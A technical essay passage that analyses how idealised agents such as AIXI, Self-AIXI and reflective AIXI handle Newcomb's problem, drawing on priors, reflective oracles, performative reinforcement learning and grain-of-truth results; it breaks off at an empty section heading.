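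To predict the next percept, the agent divides the probability of the history with that percept by the probability of the history up to and including its latest action. Both histories contain the same actions, so the policy factor cancels exactly, leaving a mixture of environments whose weights change only in response to percepts. This mixture equals AIXI's up to a constant factor, which arises because AIXI's definition assigns the prior weights slightly differently.

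The four hypotheses show the same thing. Keep the dispositions and the 90% figure, but make the prior independent by giving each hypothesis a weight of 0.25:

| Disposition and box | Prior weight | Weight after taking one box | Weight after taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| One box, empty | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
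| **Chance that the box is full** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

When the agent takes one box, it becomes 90% confident that it is disposed to one-box, but it learns nothing about the box's contents. It therefore values two-boxing at $501,000 and one-boxing at $500,000. To one-box, the agent needs a prior that correlates its disposition with the contents, and it must also update on its action.

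The best-known agent with an independent prior is Self-AIXI. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), designed it to replace most of AIXI's planning with learning. Systems such as MuZero, which learned to play board games and Atari games, train a policy to predict the moves that their own search will select, and Self-AIXI is an idealized version of this. It keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds a separate mixture over policies, ζ, to predict its own behavior. Percepts update the weights of the environments, and actions update the weights of the policies:

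$$\omega(\pi\mid h\,a\,e)=\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}$$

Self-AIXI then takes the action that would be best if it afterwards behaved as ζ predicts. It doesn't search through its own future choices. Catt and colleagues compared simplified, computable versions of the two agents in five environments. The version based on Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two.

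None of this ties Self-AIXI's choice to the prediction. Self-AIXI learns from its action which policy it is running, as in the table, but its credence about the box doesn't change. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that an embedded Bayesian agent with an independent prior behaves exactly like an agent that keeps separate beliefs about itself and its environment. This holds whether the agent plans over its whole future or looks a few steps ahead and then relies on its self-model.

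Self-prediction is still useful for other problems. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would never learn to avoid these rooms for that reason, because each time it would plan to go in and behave properly. An agent that predicts its later actions can learn that it will misbehave there. Self-AIXI's separate mixtures should be enough for this, since a policy takes percepts as input and can become erratic wherever radiation is high. Joint AIXI has the same problem as AIXI, because it ignores its self-model when it plans and assumes that it will control all its later actions. The robot has to use its self-model in planning, whereas in Newcomb's problem it matters whether the agent's beliefs about itself and about the box are correlated.

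Wyeth argues that the choice between a joint mixture and two separate ones can matter surprisingly little when hypotheses can use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that use the same device. The product of the two separate mixtures is then one of the joint mixture's hypotheses, and the two halves of the joint mixture, one predicting actions and the other percepts, are hypotheses in the separate ones. The probabilities that the two approaches give to any history therefore differ by at most a constant factor. Wyeth describes this difference as an inductive bias, which experience can correct.

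In a single game, though, a constant factor can change which action is better. In the four-hypothesis example, the correlated and independent priors assign each combination of action and contents probabilities that differ by less than a factor of five. Yet the expected payoff is $783,000 higher for one-boxing under the correlated prior and $1,000 higher for two-boxing under the independent prior.

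### Why short programs make similar agents correlated

Meulemans and colleagues argue that the designer of a joint mixture need not write correlations between the agent's actions and its environment into the prior by hand, because a prior that favors short programs already contains them.

Suppose an agent is about to play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Say the shortest program for its policy is 1,000 bits long, and the rest of the scene takes 500 bits. A program for the whole universe can contain the policy once and run it for both players. If the instruction to run it a second time takes 20 bits, the total is 1,520 bits. An independent prior encodes the agent and its environment separately. The environment contains the copy, so it takes 1,500 bits, and the agent takes another 1,000, for a total of 2,500 bits. The joint prior therefore gives this universe 2^980 times as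 much weight as the independent prior does.

Meulemans and colleagues call the exponent the degree of functional similarity between the policy and the environment:

$$S(\lambda,w)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

It is zero for every universe if the prior treats the agent and its environment as independent. Under a prior that favors short programs, it is roughly the number of bits saved by describing the two together.

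If the agent doesn't know what its policy will recommend, then in some of its hypotheses both players stay silent, and in others both confess. These hypotheses can use the same policy for both players. Hypotheses in which the players act differently in the same situation need a second policy or extra code to tell the players apart, so they have less weight. The weights therefore resemble those in the correlated prior, and the agent's silence is evidence of its partner's silence.

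The agents don't have to be exact copies. Meulemans and colleagues mention AI systems built from the same base model, organisms that share genes, and agents that have independently arrived at similar solutions to similar problems. A predictor who runs the agent's code is another example. In AIXI's mixture, a program needs an extra rule to make this predictor's forecast match the action, whereas in a joint mixture a program needs extra code to make them differ. The joint mixture saves less code when the predictor relies on rough psychological cues, because less of the agent's program can be reused to describe the predictor.

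Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior is never independent, whichever universal machine defines the program lengths. The degree of functional similarity also has no upper limit. In their proof, they construct artificial universes in which the policy and the environment share a large piece of code. They extend the proof to a wider range of programs with shared subroutines.

The theorem doesn't establish how strongly a particular agent's choice is correlated with a particular prediction, which is what Newcomb's problem depends on. The measure also counts any dependence between policy and environment, including a tendency to meet agents unlike oneself. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a strongly correlated prior can produce exactly the same mixture as an independent one, in which case the best policy is also the same.

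### Actions with probability zero

An agent that conditions on its actions has to give each of them a positive probability. The conditional probability of a percept is

$$\rho(e\mid h\,a)=\frac{\rho(h\,a\,e)}{\rho(h\,a)}$$

If the agent is certain that it won't take action a, any probability conditional on a is zero divided by zero, as in the choice between the $5 bill and the $10 bill.

Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the mixture to give positive probability to every finite history followed by any action, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty. Including one hypothesis in which all actions and percepts are random satisfies this condition. Solomonoff's mixture contains such a hypothesis, so joint AIXI is well defined.

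Updating only on percepts requires more of the agent's hypotheses than updating on actions too. When the agent conditions on an action, it needs only one hypothesis that gives the action positive probability, because those that give it zero are eliminated. Percept-only updating treats the action as an intervention and keeps every hypothesis, so each one has to specify what would follow from the action. A universe in which the agent certainly takes one box does not define conditional probabilities for what happens if it takes both. The example avoided this problem by letting agents depart from their dispositions 10% of the time.

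If an agent gives an action positive probability, the action's value is well defined, but it may not be sensible. Suppose the agent puts almost all its weight on hypotheses in which it certainly takes one box and the box is full. It puts the remaining one in a million on a hypothesis in which it is equally likely to take one box or both. One-boxing is then worth almost exactly $1,000,000. The value of two-boxing depends entirely on the last hypothesis, since two-boxing has probability zero under the others. If the box is equally likely to be full or empty under that hypothesis, two-boxing is worth $501,000 and the agent takes one box. If the box is always full under it, two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 and the agent takes both, even though it was almost certain that it would take only one.

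Wyeth considers an agent that reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain of its future decisions. If the agent used a reflective-oracle version of Solomonoff's mixture, it would never divide by zero when conditioning on an action, because every finite history has positive probability. It is an open problem what happens as learning drives the probability of some actions very close to zero.

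## What experience can teach AIXI about a predictor

An agent with a joint mixture may have to rely on a far-fetched hypothesis to value an action it almost never takes. AIXI has a related problem because its environment programs always specify what would follow from either action, but it only learns whether they are right about the action it takes. This matters for linked programs, which fill the opaque box to match the action. These programs are probably too long to affect AIXI's first choice, but AIXI's defenders expect experience to give them enough weight to affect later choices.

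### Evidence about actions never taken

Take a fixed program F, in which the opaque box is always empty, and a linked program L, which is the same except that the box is full if AIXI takes only that box. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of their weights after a history h of t cycles is

$$\frac{w(L\mid h)}{w(F\mid h)}=\frac{w(L)}{w(F)}\prod_{i\le t}\frac{L(e_i\mid h_{<i}\,a_i)}{F(e_i\mid h_{<i}\,a_i)}$$

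If AIXI has always taken both boxes, each percept has had the same probability under L as under F, so every factor in the product is one. If L is 20 bits longer than F, it has about a millionth of F's weight before the first game and still has about a millionth after ten thousand games. The relative weight of any two programs stays at its prior value if they differ only in what follows an action AIXI has never taken.

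AIXI could break the tie by taking one box as an experiment. It doesn't need any special curiosity to do this, because the AIXI equation takes into account what later percepts would reveal. Suppose that F and L are the only candidates, that L has weight l, and that M games remain, including this one. If F is true, the experiment costs $1,000. If L is true, AIXI gains $999,000 in this game and in every later one. The experiment is worthwhile if

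$$l\cdot 999{,}000\cdot M>(1-l)\cdot 1{,}000$$

If L is 20 bits longer than F, AIXI experiments when it expects to play more than about 1,050 games. If L is 100 bits longer, it must expect more than 10²⁷ games. Many versions of AIXI also discount later rewards, which limits the value of an experiment however long the agent runs.

### A single game

In a single game, AIXI cannot experiment before it chooses, and nothing it observes beforehand can favor a linked program over its fixed counterpart.

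The outcome gives AIXI some information about the predictor, but only after AIXI has chosen. Suppose linked programs have a weight of 0.0008, and the fixed programs are evenly split between a full box and an empty one. AIXI takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. This eliminates half of the fixed programs and doubles the weight of the linked programs to 0.0016, which is above the 0.001 threshold, so AIXI would take one box in a second game. But the linked programs gain weight only because half of the fixed programs predicted a full box. If AIXI was already sure that the box would be empty, as its critics expect, the linked programs gain almost nothing.

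### Watching a thousand other players

The critics allowed for an AIXI that had watched 1,000 other people play and seen the predictor get 990 of them right. Suppose about half of those players took one box, and AIXI couldn't tell in advance which ones would.

A program that lists the choices and the contents separately needs about 1,000 bits for each list. A program in which the contents normally match the choice needs only the list of choices and a note of the ten mistakes. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten games out of 1,000, so the note takes about 78 bits. The second program is therefore roughly 920 bits shorter, and AIXI becomes overwhelmingly confident that the predictor is good.

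A fixed program can explain the matches by simulating the players, and a linked program can do the same for every player except AIXI. Both save the 920 bits, so this kind of saving, which AIXI's defenders have appealed to, doesn't change the programs' relative weight. Critics add that AIXI becomes more like a CDT agent as it learns, because the surviving programs increasingly resemble physics, which has no special rule for one player.

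The critics' argument is weaker if AIXI never sees the predictor fill a box and only sees people open boxes after they have chosen. A program could then use the rule that an opaque box holds a million dollars when someone opens it without taking the other box. This rule also covers AIXI's own game, so the program is linked without a special case for AIXI. However, the program does need an exception to the rule that money stays where people put it.

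This program fails if AIXI watches the predictor put the money in each box before the player chooses, because it would have to print the contents before the choice that is supposed to determine them. Seeing more of what the predictor does therefore makes it harder for AIXI to believe that the contents depend on its own action.

### Repeated play with varying choices

AIXI is most likely to come to favor linked programs if it plays many times and varies its choice. One of AIXI's defenders imagined it living in a house that receives deliveries of money, with a predictor that is always right. On most days AIXI wants as much money as it can get, so it takes both boxes. On others it expects burglars and would rather not keep cash around, so it takes only the opaque box, which it expects to be empty, and finds a million dollars inside.

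If AIXI takes one box half the time, a fixed program that lists the boxes' contents grows by one bit per game. The linked program needs extra code to tie the contents to AIXI's choice, but that code stays the same length. Suppose it is 100 bits long. After 91 games, the linked program is only nine bits longer than the fixed one, and AIXI starts to take one box whenever it is maximizing money.

A list takes fewer bits if AIXI rarely takes one box, because the fixed program can treat a full box as a rare event. If AIXI takes one box in a fraction f of the games, the average cost per game is

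$$-f\log_2 f-(1-f)\log_2(1-f)$$

The table shows how long a linked program that starts 100 bits behind needs to reach the threshold:

| How often AIXI takes one box | Average cost of the list per game | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 1 bit | 91 |
| One game in 10 | 0.47 bits | 192 |
| One game in 100 | 0.08 bits | about 1,100 |
| Never | 0 bits | no number is enough |

An imperfect predictor slows this down only slightly. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the linked program uses about 0.08 bits per game to encode the mistakes, and with an even split of choices it needs about 98 games instead of 91.

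But a fixed program could predict the contents from the preceding history instead of listing them. If AIXI takes one box whenever the news reports burglaries, a program can fill the box on those days. This rule also has a constant length, and it is closer to what an honest predictor does. It prints the same percepts as the linked program on every history that AIXI's behavior produces. The two would differ only if AIXI took one box on a day without burglaries, which it never does, so their relative weight again doesn't change.

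Which of them has more weight then depends on whether AIXI's reasons are simpler to describe than the link. A rule about burglaries might take 50 bits, and it would beat a 100-bit link. If AIXI's reasons are so varied that a program needs 300 bits to capture them, the link wins. (Whether any program could predict AIXI in every situation is a further question about computability.)

Some programs that predict from the history give AIXI an ordinary reason to take one box. Suppose the opaque box is full whenever AIXI took one box in the previous game. The program is still fixed, but taking one box now costs $1,000 and earns an extra $1 million in the next game, so AIXI takes one box in every game except the last. AIXI can therefore learn to take one box from repeated play, even if it never comes to believe that its choice is linked to the box's contents in the same game. Critics object that this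 is a different problem from Newcomb's, where the choice doesn't affect later games.

### The choice of universal machine

When experience can't change the relative weight of two programs, the prior alone determines it, and the prior depends on which universal machine defines the program lengths. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how strong this dependence can be.

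They start with any computable policy π, such as always taking one box. They then build an environment ν that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, it pays nothing forever. The new prior puts most of its weight on this environment:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here ε is a small positive number. The result still counts as a universal mixture, because every environment keeps some weight.

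While AIXI follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so their posterior weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Leike and Hutter scale rewards so that the value of a policy lies between zero and one. Deviating from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), since ν gives no reward after a deviation. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects π to have a value above ε. If ε is 0.01, a deviation is worth at most about 0.0099. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because the prospect of "going to hell" keeps AIXI following an arbitrary policy.

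The same construction works for a policy of always taking both boxes. Leike and Hutter prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is uniquely best under some universal mixture.

Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this problem. When it predicts a computable sequence, changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. This is because the predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, while AIXI sees only what follows the action it took.

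Requiring that such machines and an ordinary machine can simulate each other with little extra code does little to exclude them. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The ordinary machine needs more to run the dogmatic machine's programs, but the extra code can still be short if the policy is simple. Someone also still has to choose the ordinary machine. Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by looking at how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the distribution over machines that his method required doesn't exist.

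Changing AIXI's choice in Newcomb's problem doesn't require a prior as extreme as a dogmatic one. With the standard prizes, a linked program can affect the choice if it is fewer than ten bits longer than the fixed programs taken together. A machine with a short built-in instruction for linking earlier events to later actions could offset a much larger difference in length. So AIXI's choice in a single game is undetermined until someone specifies the machine.

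More exploration would make AIXI less dependent on the prior. Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that adds periods of exploration. Averaged over time, its performance approaches the best possible from the situations it gets into, whichever machine it uses. But it has to try actions it believes are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous, and it may enter a trap it can't leave. Meulemans and colleagues mention another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis, much as it does under the Bayesian control rule.

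In Newcomb's problem, random exploration may also mislead the agent. Suppose the predictor knows that the agent nearly always takes both boxes but can't foresee when it will experiment. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and when the agent experiments by taking only that box, it finds nothing. The agent then has evidence against a link between its choice and the box's contents, even though an agent that reliably took one box would have found a million dollars.

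### When rewards depend on the policy

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study how ordinary learning agents behave in this situation. In a standard Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the agent's action. In what they call a Newcomblike decision process, the next state and the reward also depend directly on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

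Their main example is a self-driving car. If a car drives carefully on randomly chosen days and nobody else knows which days, careful driving may look like a good policy. But once other drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they cut it off more often, and its journeys take longer. The experiment measured the effect of careful driving but not of being known to drive carefully.

Their version of Newcomb's problem puts 5 units in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. One-boxing then pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5. The average reward of the whole policy is

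$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p$$

The average reward is highest, at 10, when the agent always takes one box. But a value-based learner estimates the average reward of each action and increasingly takes the one with the higher estimate. Its estimates are 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 5 for two-boxing, so two-boxing looks better whatever p is. As the learner shifts towards two-boxing, the predictor fills the box less often, and the average reward falls towards 5.

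The result is different if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, even when the agent chooses at random as an experiment. Bell and colleagues note that the problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process. With their prizes, one-boxing has the higher average reward if the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, and a learner that tries both actions will discover this.

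Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate for all actions, and it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate, then any policy it settles on must be strongly ratifiable. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing qualifies.

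A learner that stops trying some actions only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes have equal expected reward. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one-boxing. A learner could keep one-boxing because it no longer checks what two-boxing would pay.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he predicts you will choose. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability ½. An "epsilon-greedy" learner takes the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random experiments, so it can't settle on even odds. A "softmax" learner can mix the two actions, because its probability of choosing an action rises smoothly with that action's estimate. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action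 problem in which a softmax learner almost surely never settles either, because learning moves it away from the only strongly ratifiable policy when it gets close.

In one of their simulations, they changed the rewards in Death in Damascus so that the best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They tested softmax learners over 5,000 rounds, with at least 20,000 runs for each rate at which exploration decreased. The learners reliably found the policy if they reduced exploration slowly enough.

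In the second set of simulations, the learner played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chose moves with the same probabilities as the learner. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five runs, an epsilon-greedy learner that experimented 1% of the time kept switching between the three moves, in cycles that grew longer and longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that neither kind of learner converges in this game, but haven't proved it.

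These results don't carry over directly to AIXI. The learners keep a single estimate for each action in each state, so they can't represent the possibility that the reward depends on their policy. But AIXI's mixture includes programs in which the box's contents depend on its coming action or on its earlier behavior. AIXI also doesn't experiment at random. A predictor who knows its policy knows its action, except when actions tie, so AIXI never collects the misleading evidence that leads the learners towards two-boxing. If its prior makes it take one box from the start, it finds the box full and can keep taking one box for as long as it expects no gain from trying two.

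### Stable policies and optimal ones

Machine learning researchers have drawn a similar distinction. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies policies that change the environment in which the agent uses them. A policy is "performatively stable" if it is optimal in the environment it brings about. The paper shows that, under assumptions about how the environment responds, an agent can find such a policy by repeatedly optimizing for the current environment.

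This is close to strong ratifiability and has the same drawback. In the version of Newcomb's problem used by Bell and colleagues, one-boxing isn't stable, because it fills the opaque box and an agent facing a full box does better by taking both. Two-boxing is stable but earns half as much. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the stable policies found by earlier methods as suboptimal and sets the goal of finding an algorithm that converges to the policy with the best results once its effect on the environment is included.

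*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that an agent can reach a weaker, local kind of stability without any assumption about how the environment responds, if it draws its policy at random from a mixture. But in some environments, no mixture is stable against every alternative policy. Mixtures don't make one-boxing stable either, because whichever policy the agent draws, two-boxing would yield 5 more in the environment that policy produces. Only a mixture that always takes both boxes is stable.

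An agent can avoid this by evaluating whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent, with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. For each candidate policy, the agent calculated how often the predictor would fill the opaque box and what the policy would earn. It took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy with these prizes. But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the prizes and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn from experience.

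## Whether AIXI's hypotheses can include a predictor of AIXI

AIXI can only learn to favor hypotheses it already has. Those hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute everything AIXI would do, so none of them describes a world that contains an exact simulation of AIXI. This inability to represent the predictor may be enough to explain why AIXI does badly in Newcomb's problem. AIXI's critics instead blame its failure to treat its own action as evidence about the prediction. One can test the two explanations by giving AIXI the ability to represent its predictor without changing how it treats actions. Theorists have designed such an agent, and it still takes both boxes unless linked programs have enough weight.

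### Why no program can compute AIXI's choices

In a repeated version of Death in Damascus, AIXI goes to Damascus or Aleppo every day and earns 1 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't. If some program could compute AIXI's choice in every situation, Death could run it each morning and catch AIXI every time. The whole world, including Death, would then be computable, so AIXI's mixture would contain a program for that world.

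Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, cite Hutter's result that a Bayesian agent's expectations about the policy it actually follows become accurate. AIXI would therefore come to expect almost nothing from its own choices. But the correct program never makes a wrong prediction, so its weight never falls below its prior value, which might be one in a million. According to that program, the other city pays 1, so going there is always worth at least a millionth to AIXI. Once AIXI expects less than that from its own choice, it must prefer the other city, and the program that was supposed to compute its choices is wrong. (The argument assumes that AIXI discounts later rewards at a constant rate.)

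*On the Computability of AIXI* proves that AIXI isn't computable even in the weaker sense of having an anytime algorithm. Such an algorithm gives preliminary answers that eventually become correct, although you never know when they have. Exact ties are one obstacle, because the estimated values of two equally good actions can keep changing places forever. There is an anytime algorithm for an agent whose expected reward comes within any chosen margin of AIXI's. Solomonoff's mixture also has one, which runs more and more programs for longer and longer and adds up the weights of those that match the data.

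Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as harder to compute than the environments in its mixture. AIXI's hypotheses therefore do not include a world that contains a second AIXI or a predictor that evaluates the AIXI equation exactly.

### Two players who model each other

Adding stronger hypotheses doesn't fix this, because each addition creates the need for another. Suppose that players A and B each need hypotheses about the other. If A considers every computable policy that B might have, A's best policy resembles AIXI's and isn't computable. B therefore has to consider stronger policies, such as those of programs that can consult a "halting oracle", an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program ever stops. But B's best policy is then harder to compute than any policy B considers, so A's hypotheses don't include it. If A adds it, A's best policy changes, and B's hypotheses no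 longer include A's policy.

Letting the players read each other's source code doesn't help. If A runs B's program to see what B will do, and B's program runs A's, neither program finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who concluded that a machine could predict its opponents perfectly or take part in the game, but not both.

This question matters to game theorists because of a result that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. If each player in an infinitely repeated game gives some positive probability to the others' actual strategies, a "grain of truth", and responds as well as possible given its beliefs, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best policies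 for players who believe their opponents' policies come from that class.

It is easy to find small classes of policies that contain a best response to any of their members. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which every policy stays silent until some chosen round, or until the other player confesses, and confesses forever after. The class loses this property if you add tit-for-tat, which starts by staying silent and then copies the other player's last move. After a round in which both players confessed, a patient player who thinks its opponent may be playing tit-for-tat can do best by staying silent once to restore cooperation, but the original policies would all keep confessing.

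### How a reflective oracle avoids contradiction

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano broke the regress with a device they call a reflective oracle. A program can ask it whether a given machine M will output 1 with a probability greater than p. M can involve chance and can consult the same oracle. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
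- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, and it may choose at random.

The third rule avoids a version of the liar paradox in which M queries the oracle about whether M itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that M outputs 1 | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
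| 1 | 0 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |

Only the middle row is consistent. If the oracle answers yes half the time, M outputs 1 half the time, and the rules then allow the oracle to answer at random.

An ordinary halting oracle can't answer questions about machines that use it, so theorists use a hierarchy in which each oracle answers questions about the machines below it. *Embedded Agency* describes a reflective oracle as one that serves as its own oracle machine, which removes the need for the hierarchy.

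A machine may also run forever without printing anything. The oracle can assign the probability of this to either output, which turns every semimeasure into an ordinary probability distribution.

### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can satisfy these rules for all machines at once, using a fixed-point theorem of the kind used to show that Nash equilibria exist. Any guess about how often the oracle answers yes to each question determines how every machine behaves, and the machines' behavior determines which answers the rules permit. A reflective oracle is a guess that the rules permit, given the behavior it produces. If the oracle had to answer every question with a definite yes or no, the permitted answer would jump at the threshold, and the liar machine would have no solution. Allowing every mixture of yes and no at the threshold removes the jump,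 so the theorem applies.

That proof doesn't show how to find an oracle, but Leike and colleagues give an anytime algorithm for one. The algorithm numbers all possible questions. At stage k, it has tentative answers to the first k questions, each a probability rounded to a multiple of 2 to the power −k. It checks these answers by running the machines those questions are about for k steps. If the answers break no rule so far, it tries to extend them to question k + 1. If it can't, it changes an earlier answer.

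Each stage has only finitely many options, so the algorithm can return to a given stage only finitely often. It can't run out of options altogether, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers always pass the check. Each tentative answer therefore eventually stops changing, although nobody can tell when it has.

Leike and colleagues also prove that you can't use a reflective oracle to decide whether programs halt, even though it answers questions about the behavior of arbitrary machines. Because the oracle can answer randomly and fill in missing outputs, its answers don't reveal whether a program halts.

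### An AIXI that can model its equals

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used these oracles in 2015 to construct a version of AIXI now called reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a machine with access to a particular reflective oracle can compute. Its mixture of these environments is also one of them, and the agent can find its best action with a single query to the oracle.

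Suppose that it has two actions, a and b, and that their values, V(a) and V(b), lie between 0 and 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{1+V(a)-V(b)}{2}$$

and asks whether this is greater than ½. If a is better, the oracle has to say yes and the agent takes a. If b is better, the oracle has to say no and the agent takes b. If they are equally good, it doesn't matter what the oracle says.

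Reflective AIXI needs only the oracle to choose its actions, so its policy is no harder to compute than its hypotheses. Each copy of reflective AIXI therefore considers worlds that contain several copies. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent approach to making AIXI part of its world, and point out that reflective AIXI, unlike AIXI, has an anytime algorithm. They think its main limitation is that it still assumes unbounded computing power.

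Fallenstein and colleagues show that when agents that choose in this way play a game once, knowing the rules and one another's programs, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium of the game also corresponds to some reflective oracle. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, both agents choose heads with probability 1/2, and their randomness comes from the oracle. If two drivers have to choose a side of the road, both choose left under one oracle and right under another.

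### Learning to play against equals

Agents that have to learn the game may not reach an equilibrium, even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. The agent that wins when the coins match repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The second agent wins only a third of the time, though it could win every round by playing the opposite of the pattern. Neither agent experiments if each has a dogmatic prior that makes it expect zero reward forever after any deviation. Leike and colleagues prove that agents using Thompson sampling, which adds exploration, converge to approximate equilibria in any computable game, whether or not they know the rules.

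Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, study the repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer considered. They say that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, didn't fully state or prove a solution for this case. They construct the required class of policies and prove that, when the game is known, players who maximize expected reward approach an equilibrium without added exploration. The players don't need to know that their opponents reason as they do. They also extend reflective oracles to machines with more than two possible outputs, and use them to give Self-AIXI consistent beliefs about its own policy.

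Earlier work suggested that such a result was impossible. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that if you change each player's rewards by a small random amount, rational players will almost never be exactly indifferent between two actions. They therefore won't randomize, so in a game like matching pennies they can't all be both rational and able to predict one another. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players face only a countable set of games, which rules out arbitrary random changes, and that the oracle can fill in missing probabilities to make two actions exactly equal in value.

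As that reply shows, the oracle coordinates the players' beliefs, and they all have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify this assumption for people in general, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

### An exact predictor in Newcomb's problem

Reflective AIXI can model a copy of itself, but it doesn't treat its own action as evidence of what the copy will do. Let π₁ be the agent's policy and π₂ its opponent's, and suppose that they choose at the same time, after the same history. The probability that the opponent takes action b, given that the agent takes action a, is

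$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{\pi_1(a)\,\pi_2(b)}{\pi_1(a)}=\pi_2(b)$$

The agent's own policy cancels out, and Wyeth and colleagues prove that this holds for games of any length. The environment a player faces depends on the game and the other players' policies, but not on the player's own policy. This makes reflective AIXI a decoupled agent, meaning that its beliefs about its environment are independent of its beliefs about its own policy.

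In a single prisoner's dilemma against its copy, it therefore confesses, as a CDT agent would, and so does the copy. (In a repeated game, two copies may cooperate because each expects the other to retaliate, but then staying silent has good effects and isn't just good news.)

None of these papers applies reflective oracles to Newcomb's problem, but the result can be worked out. Suppose the predictor queries the oracle on whether reflective AIXI will take one box with probability greater than ½, and fills the opaque box if the answer is yes. The program for this environment contains an exact predictor of the agent and is one of the agent's hypotheses. Because the program is fixed, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

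Dividing these values by $1,001,000 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent then queries the oracle about a machine that outputs 1 with a probability of about 0.5005. This is above ½, so the oracle must answer yes, and the agent takes both boxes. The probability that it takes one box is therefore zero, so the oracle answers no to the predictor and the opaque box is empty. The oracle never has to randomize, and every reflective oracle gives the same answers, so the doubts about a shared oracle don't matter here. The agent represents its predictor perfectly, knows that the box is empty, and gets $1,000.

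So AIXI's inability to represent an exact predictor can't be why it takes both boxes. The reflective oracle doesn't force an agent to reason causally either, since Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles for agents that condition on their own actions.

Reflective AIXI still has linked programs among its hypotheses, and it takes one box if their weight is above 0.001. But it has no stopping programs, because the oracle supplies a percept whenever a program would otherwise print nothing.

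In repeated play, the ability to represent the predictor may even make an agent slower to take one box. In the example of the house with the burglars, AIXI has varying reasons for its choices. If those choices follow no computable rule, every fixed program in AIXI's mixture that predicts them eventually makes mistakes, and the linked program gains weight relative to it. Reflective AIXI has a better fixed hypothesis, in which the predictor queries the oracle about what the agent will do. Except when the agent randomizes, this hypothesis outputs the same percepts as the linked program on every history that the agent's policy produces, so the linked program can't gain weight relative to it.

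### A predictor that always expects two-boxing

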